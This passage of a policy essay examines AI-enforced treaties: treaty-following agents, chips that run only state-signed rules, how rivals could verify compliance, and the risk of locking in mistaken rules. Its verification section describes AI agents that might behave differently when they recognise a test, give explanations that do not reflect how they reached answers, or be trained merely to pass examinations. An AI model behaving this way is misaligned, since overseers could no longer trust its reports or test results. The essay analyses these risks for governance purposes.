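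Someone must also decide what the treaty means. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or the treaty could set its own rules and create a tribunal whose rulings the agents had to consult. Leaving interpretation to each side's agents would be risky, because language models tend to favour the reading their users prefer. American and Chinese agents could each follow their own reading of Trump and Xi's vague promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, and accuse each other of breaking it. A tribunal could settle the dispute, but a member could prevent this by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did at the WTO.

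### How could a rival check the agents?

Proving that a rival's agents follow the treaty is harder than writing it. The governments could publish the agents' instructions and test the agents together, but they would also need something like the sealed chips to confirm that the agents in use were the ones they had tested. Reading an agent's written reasoning is only a partial check. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which models correctly explained how lawyers identify customary international law and gave plausible answers, but hadn't used that method to reach them.

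Tests are also poor at finding rare failures. If an agent would breach the treaty in one situation in a thousand, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that to 5%. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the agent can't tell the two apart. Duclaux and colleagues likewise note that if a rival can observe a program only on test inputs, the program can behave differently on all the others.

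Evidence from 2026 suggests that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Writing for a research team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. A government could also train an agent to pass a treaty's examination without making it follow the treaty. Kutasov and colleagues did find that training models to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over to quite different situations. This is promising, but a rival would want much stronger evidence before giving up its own means of retaliation.

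### Does authority disappear or move?

Even if chips could block forbidden runs without a court, people would still have to write the rules and update them as AI changes. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the chips would accept new rules only with digital signatures from certain states. Each set of rules would expire after a few months so that owners couldn't keep using an old one, and the chips would then stop unless the states had signed new rules or extended the old ones.

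Suppose three blocs hold the signing keys and must all agree to any new rule. No bloc can impose a rule on another, so there is still no common authority above them. The difficulty comes when the old rules are about to expire and the blocs can't agree on new ones.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | How a bloc could abuse the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Three | Any one bloc can threaten to shut down everybody's chips |
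| Two | Any two blocs can make demands of the third |
| One | A bloc can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for itself |

If two blocs could also change the rules by majority vote, they could slow down a type of chip used mainly by the third. The two would then act as a common authority over the third, using the chips to enforce their decisions. Countries that import all their chips would be in an even weaker position, although Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key. Unlike countries with their own chip factories, importers couldn't leave gradually by making unrestricted chips.

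With treaty-following agents, authority would move to the tribunal that interprets the text and to whoever trains and tests the agents. Automation usefully limits what each government can do on its own between updates, but the parties still need to agree on who may change the rules, which automation cannot settle for them.

### When the rule is a mistake

Automated enforcement could also make an agreement too hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do all human work could hold an institution to a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Human institutions change because their members die, reinterpret old texts or rebel. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally and correct copying errors. It could also keep copies of the original systems, consult them when the goals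 were unclear, and compare later systems with them to detect drift. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave the institution the means to defend itself, little could remove it. The argument depends on developers being able to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, which they can't yet do.

Successors who abandon inherited promises have mostly threatened the agreements discussed so far, but they also let societies correct mistakes. Voters could not have ended America's ban on alcohol if machines that nobody could reprogram had enforced it.

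Whether permanence is worth that risk depends on how likely the rule is to be mistaken. Suppose a rule does 2 units of good a year if it is sound and 4 units of harm a year if it is mistaken. Later governments will learn which it is and, if they are able to, will repeal a mistaken rule, but they might also repeal a sound one. If there is a 30% chance that the rule is mistaken, it is better to let them decide unless the chance that they would repeal a sound rule is above about 86%. If there is only a 5% chance that the rule is mistaken, a permanent rule is better once the chance that they would repeal a sound one is above about 10%. Few rules about AI written in 2026 deserve 95% confidence, given how quickly a compute threshold of 10^26 operations stopped identifying frontier models.

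A mistaken rule could become hard to remove long before AI can run whole institutions. If every bloc must sign a change to the chips' rules, a bloc that gains from a bad rule can veto its repeal. For example, a cap on training that preserved the leader's advantage could outlast the danger that justified it. Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet that would let rules become looser but never stricter. This would prevent some abuses but also stop governments from tightening the rules in response to a new danger. They also suggest that chips could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when the rules expire, so that hospitals and small users could keep using them while governments negotiated.

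An ordinary treaty may last longer if it stays in force until a member withdraws. But when machines enforce the rules and most members have no practical way to leave, it is safer for new restrictions to expire unless governments renew them.
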